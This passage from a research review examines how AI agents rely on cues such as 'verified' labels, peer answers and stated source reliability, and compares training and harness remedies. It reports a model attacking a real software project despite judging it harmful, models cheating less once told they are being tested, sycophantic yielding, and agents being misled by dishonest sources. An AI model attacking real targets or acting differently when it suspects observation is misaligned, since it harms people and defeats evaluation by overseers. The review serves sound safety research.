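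This suggests that a model combining several sources often doesn't detect the flaw, at least not in a form these probes can read. In those cases, the developer has to get the model to run the check, rather than get it to act on a flaw it has already detected.

In another experiment, the researchers added noise to Qwen's internal representation of the analyst's message, then restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured how much of the original estimate came back. The pattern across layers was nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics, which also suggests that the model processes both in much the same way.

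The evidence from probes has limits. The average for single claims makes the models look better than it should, because some probes ranked the prompts in reverse order in a new scenario and the researchers counted this as success. These reversals make it unlikely that the models have one general signal for impossible numbers. Pradhan and Goley say they cannot rule out that the model encodes the flaw in a more complicated form. A probe can also find information that has no effect on the model's choices, as it did with the authority direction in Gemma-4. Probes are most useful for choosing between explanations of a failure that a behavioral test has already found.

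### Replaying a recorded run

To find which cue caused a particular failure in real use, investigators can replay the recorded run with one thing changed, as Anthropic did after its cybersecurity incidents. Designed scenarios can't identify that cue. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies replay to search agents. It deletes one document from the results at a single step, keeps everything before that step the same, and observes what the agent does next.

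The UK AI Security Institute used replays to investigate the July 2026 test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the run in simulation with edited information about the target. They found that the model often attacked even in versions where it answered, when asked separately, that this would harm a real person.

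A model may continue the same history differently each time, so a replay also needs a control. Suppose the museum agent gives the right closing time in 60% of replays after we delete the word "verified", and in 50% of replays with nothing changed. Deleting the word then accounts for only 10 percentage points. *ReplayRCA* (2026) replaces one of the agent's actions rather than a cue. For its control, it repeats the original action and lets the agent generate the rest of the run again. Before changing anything, its software repeats every earlier action and checks that the results match the record exactly.

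Replays become harder to interpret once the agent has changed the world. Suppose the agent read the "verified" page and then booked a tour for half past five. If we delete the page from its history but leave the booking in place, the agent is in an unlikely situation, with a booking it had no reason to make. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that editing the history this way measures only the direct effect of what the agent sees. To measure the whole effect of the page, we have to restart from before the agent read it, or change the booking as well.

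### Models that recognize a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the LessWrong writer peralice (2026), describes a small experiment that gives reason to doubt this. The task offered the model a tempting way to cheat, and some runs began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. This line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work and one environment.

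A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may act more recklessly than it would on a real network, and one that suspects its conduct is being tested may act more carefully, so either belief can distort a test's result. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognized the simulation so often. They also could not tell whether newer Claude models attacked less because they were better aligned or because they more often suspected a test.

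Tests of cue reliance are partly protected from the effects of a model recognizing a test, because they compare two versions of a task that look equally artificial. If the model is generally more careful in tests, it will be more careful on both versions, and much of the effect will cancel out. The comparison still misleads if recognizing the test changes how the model treats the cue. For example, a model that treats a prompt as a likely trick question may give the word "verified" little weight in a test but rely on it on a real web page.

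Researchers can make a model less likely to recognize a test by building it with pages and records from real use. They can also use peralice's method and run the test with and without a line that identifies it as a test. If the model's reliance on the cue changes, the laboratory figure is a poor guide to how the agent behaves in real use. If it stays the same, that is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognized the test without being told.

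## Training and design that make reliance selective

Suppose a test shows that the museum agent trusts the word "verified" as much on a site that adds it automatically as on one whose staff check every entry. The aim should be selective reliance, with the agent discounting the word on the first site but still trusting it on the second. Training the agent on thousands of pages where the word is misleading, and rewarding it for resisting, would probably make it stop trusting the careful site too.

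### What the training tasks must contain

Suppose an agent answers 70% of questions correctly on its own. Half of the questions come with a cue that is right 90% of the time, and the other half with a cue that is right 20% of the time. Each question has many possible answers, so the agent can't identify the right answer just by knowing that a cue is probably wrong.

| What the agent does | Good-cue tasks | Poor-cue tasks | Overall |
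|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the cue | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Always ignores the cue | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follows it only where it is good | 90% | 70% | 80% |

Training on misleading cues alone can move an agent from the first row to the second, which raises its score by 15 points. A test made up of misleading cues would then show no remaining problem. But because the training never rewarded following a cue, it gave the agent no reason to learn the selective policy in the third row. An agent that already relied on cues selectively would lose 10 points from the same training.

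Adding good cues to the training isn't enough either. If a share *g* of the training tasks have the good cue and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, the cue is right with probability

0.9*g* + 0.2(1 − *g*) = 0.2 + 0.7*g*

This exceeds the agent's own 70% only when *g* is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the two kinds of task look the same, the agent can't learn to treat them differently, so its best policy is to follow every cue when good cues are that common and to ignore every cue otherwise.

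The training tasks must therefore include both kinds of cue, with a visible sign of which is which, such as a record of how often a site has been right. The sign need not be perfect. If it is right with probability *s*, an agent that follows the cue only when the sign says it is good will score

½[0.9*s* + 0.7(1 − *s*)] + ½[0.7*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*)] = 0.45 + 0.35*s*

That is 80% for a perfect sign and 62.5% for one no more accurate than a coin toss. If the sign is less than about 71% accurate, the agent does better to ignore every cue than to use the sign. The agent also needs to see the same sign in deployment, and people who want to mislead the agent must find the sign hard to forge.

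### Training in one direction

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, compared one-sided training with balanced training. They had two models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many right answers it led to, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. Some models saw only examples of resisting a wrong argument, some saw only examples of accepting a right one, and some saw equal numbers of both. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

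| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 59% | 43% |
| Accept only | 28% | 57% | 43% |
| Resist only | 55% | 19% | 37% |
| Balanced | 62% | 60% | 61% |

Training the model only to resist made it worse overall than not training it. Balanced training also raised the score of the larger Llama-3.1-70B from 58% to 75%.

The examples contained no record of either debater's reliability, so the trained models must have used some other cue. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether the 8B model would switch, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the other one. How confident the other debater sounded made no significant difference. The model had apparently learned to compare how plausible the two answers were. This works for trivia the model has partly learned, but it would not help much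 with the closing time of a museum that was not in its training data.

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on questions with two options and an invented claim about which one most people choose. When the claim was always wrong in training, the share of the model's choices that stayed the same after it saw a wrong claim rose from 64% to 84%. But the share that stayed the same after a right claim fell from 90% to 71%, so the model seems to have learned to go against the claimed majority.

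Their own method makes the claim right exactly half the time and rewards correct answers, with no bonus for agreeing with the claim. Accuracy rose from 70% to 83% when the claim was wrong and from 84% to 92% when it was right. This is a good way to teach a model to ignore a worthless cue, but it gives the model no practice in recognizing a cue that is right nine times out of ten.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on examples of confirming users' correct answers to arithmetic problems learned to confirm wrong answers too.

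Training on both kinds of example doesn't always work, even when they are visibly different. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four open models either bare pushback from a user, such as "Are you sure?", or a reference note with real evidence. Training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist the pushback made it give in 33 points less often on a set of fact-checking questions, but also made it use good evidence about 50 points less often. When they trained the models on both goals together, 7 of the 16 combinations of model and data set still failed to improve on both.

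Ma and colleagues found that many of the same neurons and attention heads were involved in both behaviors, which may explain the link between them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models that gave way to users more also updated more on useful information, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models. The pattern included models whose system prompts warned against sycophancy, so a low sycophancy score may only mean that a model updates less in general.

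### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to answer alike with and without an irrelevant cue. *Position* (2026) writes the general aim as

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

where *x* is a question, *g* adds the cue, and *f* is the model's answer.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two ways to keep a user's remark from changing a model's answer. In bias-augmented consistency training, the model first answers a plain question. The researchers then add a remark such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" and train the model to give its original answer. In activation consistency training, they train the model so that its internal activations for the question with the remark match those for the plain question. Neither method needs an answer key, because the model's own outputs or activations serve as the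 training targets.

Both methods helped on the researchers' test, in which the user always suggested a wrong answer. Gemma 3 27B avoided the suggestion 68% of the time before training and 80% afterward with either method, and its accuracy on plain questions did not fall. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86% and gained 3 points from the first method and almost nothing from the second. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might learn to ignore too much.

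An older method, from Jerry Wei and colleagues, fine-tuned models on synthetic examples in which the user's opinion was unrelated to the truth. It needed correct answers to train on, and older training sets of this kind can go out of date. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5, its accuracy on plain questions fell from 90% to 66%. Consistency training avoids outdated answers because the model generates fresh ones, but it doesn't prevent one-sidedness. Ma and colleagues also found one-sidedness when they tried supervised training in the style of Wei's method.

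Consistency training always rewards the answer the model would have given without the cue, so a model can meet the target perfectly by ignoring the cue. This is right for a worthless cue, such as the color of a "verified" badge. But in the invented example, a perfectly consistent agent scores 70% no matter how good half of the cues are.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested this prediction with four versions of the method on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took questions that the models got wrong on their own and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. Afterward they followed both much less, and the drop was about as large for right suggestions as for wrong ones.

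The cue's position in the prompt mattered more than whether the cue was right. The researchers put every training cue before the question. Training usually had a large effect on cues placed before the answer options and a much smaller effect on cues placed after them. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong cues. A developer who tested only the position used in training would miss this.

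Gupta and colleagues then tried training targets that took account of whether the cue was right. In one version, they corrected the target whenever the cue named the right answer and the model's own answer was wrong. The models still didn't become selective, and mostly the training just had less effect, as the invented example would suggest. "I believe the answer is B" looks the same whether B is right or wrong, so the only available sign was the model's own knowledge, and it had already answered these questions wrong. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The test was therefore hard, and its result doesn't show that these models couldn't use a better sign.

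### Making reliability visible

In *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B first works out an answer from evidence that justifies a certain level of confidence, *p*. A source then gives the opposite answer and states the probability, *r*, that its answer is right. The model should switch only if *r* is greater than *p*. The same rule applies to an agent deciding whether to defer to a website.

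They first trained the model without accounting for the source's reliability. They rewarded it for resisting bare pressure and for accepting testimony, and varied the weight of the reward for accepting testimony.

| Training | Accepted a reliable source | Rejected a worthless source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 52% |
| No weight on accepting | 0% | 85% |
| Medium weight | 54% | 30% |
| High weight | 97% | 0% |

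No setting produced a model that did both well. Settings that made the model less stubborn also made it more gullible, and training left it worse at telling the sources apart than it had been before.

Yang and Yeung then trained the model on examples that covered many combinations of *r* and *p*, with the right action for each. With a reliability of 75%, the right action was to switch when the model's own confidence was 70% but not when it was 80%, so the model couldn't succeed by memorizing which sources to trust. It made the right decision 84% of the time, up from 64% before training. It also did fairly well on reliability values it had never seen, and on percentages after training only on decimals.

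The training method mattered as well as the data. These gains came from preference training, in which a model learns to favor the better of two answers. Supervised fine-tuning, which only shows the model good answers to imitate, reached 50% on the same targets.

But training also taught the model to believe the reliability figure that a source gave in its own message, which is a serious weakness. When an independent audit gave a different figure, the model followed the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% before training. A dishonest source could therefore persuade the model just by claiming to be right 95% of the time. Yang and Yeung suggest adding training examples in which an audit contradicts the source's claim.

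### KAIROS and peers with a history

Agents that work together can build a record of how their peers have behaved. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called KAIROS to test how models use such a record. In each quiz-style test, the model sees earlier questions with its own answers and those of its simulated peers, then a new question that the peers have already answered.

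The researchers tailor the test to each model. They first ask the model all of the questions alone, to learn which answer it prefers and how confident it is. They then assign each peer one of three behaviors for the new question:

| Peer's behavior | If the model was right alone | If the model was wrong alone |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Gives the same right answer | Gives the same wrong answer |
| Hard opposition | Gives the most tempting wrong answer | Gives a different tempting wrong answer |
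| Easy opposition | Gives the least tempting wrong answer | Gives the right answer |

They also vary how often the peers agreed with the model in earlier rounds, from never to always, and call this the peers' trust level.

The benchmark reports two rates. Resistance, *R*, is the share of right answers that the model keeps after seeing its peers' answers. Utility, *U*, is the share of wrong answers that it corrects. If the model is right with probability *p* on its own, its accuracy among peers is

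*pR* + (1 − *p*)*U*

If a model is right 70% of the time alone, and after seeing its peers' answers it keeps 80% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones, its accuracy falls to 65% (0.56 + 0.09).

Song and colleagues tried three remedies on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The first was prompting. One prompt told the model to be confident and judge its peers critically, and another asked it to reconsider its first answer. Average accuracy with peers present was 52% with the first prompt and 48% with the second. Most models became more sensitive to their peers, losing a larger share of their solo accuracy when peers were present. The request to reconsider made the Llama models considerably more sensitive, but made Qwen2.5-7B less so.

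Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers did worse, at 44%. It raised utility by about 7 points but lowered resistance by about 16, so the models fixed a few more mistakes but abandoned many more right answers. They got much better at accepting a peer's right answer when their own was wrong. But when peers offered a tempting wrong answer, the models sometimes did worse than before training.

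Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for correct final answers, worked best. The best version included the peers' answers and history in the training examples and let the model reason freely. It scored 66% alone and 61% among peers, and it improved utility while keeping resistance close to its original level. Versions trained without peers sometimes did well alone, but their scores dropped more when peers were present. Rewarding the model for simulating a debate in its reasoning didn't help.

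It is unclear whether reinforcement learning also made the models less sensitive to their peers. According to the paper's summary, they became more sensitive than the untrained models, but in its detailed results the best version was about the same. Much of the improvement may come from the models getting better at answering the questions.

KAIROS also can't show whether a model has learned whom to trust, because its track records say nothing about who is right. If the three behaviors are equally common, a peer is right one time in three on the new question, whatever its history. A peer that disagrees with the model is right even less often. For a model that is 60% accurate alone, the figure is

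(0.4 × ⅓) ÷ ⅔ = 20%

The best policy is therefore to ignore disagreement from peers, as in the poor half of the invented example.

The untrained models used the history. When peers offered Qwen2.5-14B a tempting wrong answer, it kept its right answer less often if those peers had always agreed with it than if they never had. Trusting peers who have agreed with it may be sensible elsewhere, since someone who often agrees with a competent judge is probably competent too, but training on KAIROS would tend to remove this habit.

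### Learning whom to trust

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later project with some of the same researchers, used histories that do predict which peer is right. In its first experiments, one of two peers was right in all five earlier rounds and on the new question, while the other was wrong every time.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy, but little of the gain came from models learning which peer to trust. The researchers checked this by swapping the peers' roles on the new question, so that the peer with the perfect record was now wrong. A model that relied on the history should have done much worse. When Qwen2.5-3B could read its peers' reasoning on math problems, the swap lowered its accuracy only from 86% to 81%. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 49%. The model was relying heavily on its peers' current answers and making little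 use of their records.

Epistemic Context Learning divides the task into two stages to prevent this:

1. The model sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer. In one version, it must also name the most reliable peer.
2. The model sees the profiles, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the original history, and gives its own answer.

In the first stage, the model does not see the current answers, so they cannot distract it. The researchers also rewarded small models for naming the right peer. When they added this reward without separating the stages, accuracy on the math problems fell from 73% to 62%, because the models guessed which peer was reliable from the current answers instead of the history.

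The main tests used four peers and harder questions. In the natural setting, the peers were one strong model and three weak ones. In the adversarial setting, one peer always argued for the right answer and the other three argued for wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on general-knowledge questions when the model saw its peers' final answers without their reasoning. "Without history" means the model saw only the current answers.

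| Model | Alone | Natural, without history | Natural, two stages | Adversarial, without history | Adversarial, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (trained) | 70% | 68% | 71% | 70% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80% | 81% | 84% | 83% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 86% | 87% | 86% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 82% | 86% | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88% | 86% | 91% | 97% |

Only the smallest model in the table had extra training. Splitting the task into two stages was enough to improve the others, so a developer could add these stages to a harness without changing the model.

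The gains were small when the peers were making honest mistakes, and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse. The test had only 90 questions, so a 2-point difference is two questions. The large gains in the adversarial setting depended on having a peer that was always right. A model that identifies this peer can score 100% by copying it, but real teams rarely include one.

A model that learns to trust peers with good records can be misled if their later answers are worse. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the peers' roles after the history, models using the two stages did much worse, and Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. A dishonest agent could answer correctly for a while and then lie on an important question. Even an honest peer may have earned its record on easier questions. An agent should therefore keep updating its profiles and note what kind of question each peer got right.

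### Telling the model about its situation

A developer can also write guidance on how the model's situation differs from a person's. For example, the developer might explain that other agents may be copies of the same model, that anyone can put "verified" on a web page, or that a job that takes a person a day may take the agent ten minutes. A model trained on human writing could easily assume otherwise.

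Short written instructions have had mixed results. In Yang and Yeung's experiment, telling the untrained model to weigh sources by their stated reliability raised its share of right decisions from 64% to 72%, less than half of the gain from training. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, prompts that warned Qwen3-4B about bias lowered its accuracy on plain questions from 66% to 41% in one set of subjects, but only from 77% to 75% in another. Instructions to check statistics made most models more distrustful in general, although a rule about weighing evidence, placed beside a list of the facts, helped two Qwen models use their sources' track records.

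Facts about the specific case seem to work better than general warnings. In the earlier experiments, agents changed what they did when told that an appointment had passed or that a target was live. An agent warned only that peers may be copies still doesn't know whether its own five peers are, so the warning would be most useful to an agent that could find out.

None of these experiments tested Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, the documents in which the two companies describe how their models should behave. Both are much longer than any of these prompts, and guidance used in training could have a different effect from a few lines in a prompt.

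### Changing the surroundings

In the invented example, if the agent's builders know which cues are good, they can apply the best policy themselves by showing the agent those cues and hiding the poor ones. This raises the agent's score from 55% to 80% without any training, and the agent doesn't have to recognize which kind of task it is facing.

For a team of agents, the simplest change is to collect every agent's answer before any of them sees another's. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had to do this to get any real disagreement in their debates, because the second model otherwise tended to adopt the first one's answer. This keeps the answers independent and adds little more than some waiting.

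Answering separately first doesn't keep models from being swayed in the discussion that follows. When Llama-3.1-70B debated the weaker 8B model, both answered separately first, but the team's final accuracy still depended on which model spoke first. If the stronger model did, it was also the first to respond to its partner's answer, and the weaker model often talked it out of a correct answer. Balanced training of the stronger model removed most of this effect. Without that training, a builder could save the separate answers, compare them with the final one, and require a reason for any change.

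Hiding popularity counts would prevent the kind of herding seen in the song experiment, but later agents would lose whatever the earlier ones learned. A good compromise may be for the harness to show what share of the agents that opened a song went on to recommend it. Early agents would still influence later ones, so the harness might hide even this figure until enough agents have chosen without it.

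Recorded provenance means keeping a note with each claim of who observed it, when, and how it reached the agent. Models can use such notes, as the tests with repeated and separate observations showed. But the harness has to write the notes from its own records. If it copies a web page's own account of its origins, the page's author can falsely mark a claim as verified.

Labels showing a shared origin are riskier. The models tested by Soffer and colleagues were more likely to follow a wrong majority when it belonged to their own family. Telling an agent that five answers came from copies of one model, so that it counts them as one, could therefore make it more likely to follow a wrong answer. It is safer for the harness to combine the five answers into one before the agent sees them. In the earlier example of five peers who disagree, the agent would then rightly keep its own answer. The builder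 has to be sure that the answers share an origin, because combining five independent judgments would throw away very strong evidence.

### What each approach costs

Retraining requires access to the model's weights, which most companies that build on commercial models don't have. It also takes a lot of computing power, and one of the four consistency methods that Gupta and colleagues tested generates 256 answers for each training question. The improvement can fade, too. After a short round of ordinary fine-tuning, their trained Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of it. Most of this loss seems to have been a general effect of the fine-tuning, since the model without consistency training also became easier to sway.

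A change to the harness works with any model and is easy to undo, but the builder pays for it on every task. Suppose retraining costs $50,000 and a second model call, such as the one that writes profiles of peers, adds one cent per task. Retraining becomes cheaper after five million tasks. If the builder replaces the model every six months and has to train each new one, retraining is cheaper only if the product handles more than five million tasks in that time. Many products never reach that number, but a popular shopping agent could pass it in days.

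The harness also can't fix environments that its builder doesn't control. A shop can stop showing agents a misleading count, but an agent on the open web will visit thousands of sites whose owners want it to see one. The model has to judge cues for itself on those sites, so the companies that train models have a reason to pay for selective training even when a single customer would not.

The two approaches could also compensate for each other's weaknesses. The model that Yang and Yeung trained used reliability figures well but accepted whatever figure a source gave for itself. A harness could replace that figure with one measured from the source's past answers. The model would then get the kind of figure it was trained to use, from someone with no reason to inflate it. None of the experiments described here tested this combination, and it would work only for sources that the agent's builder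 has seen often enough to measure.
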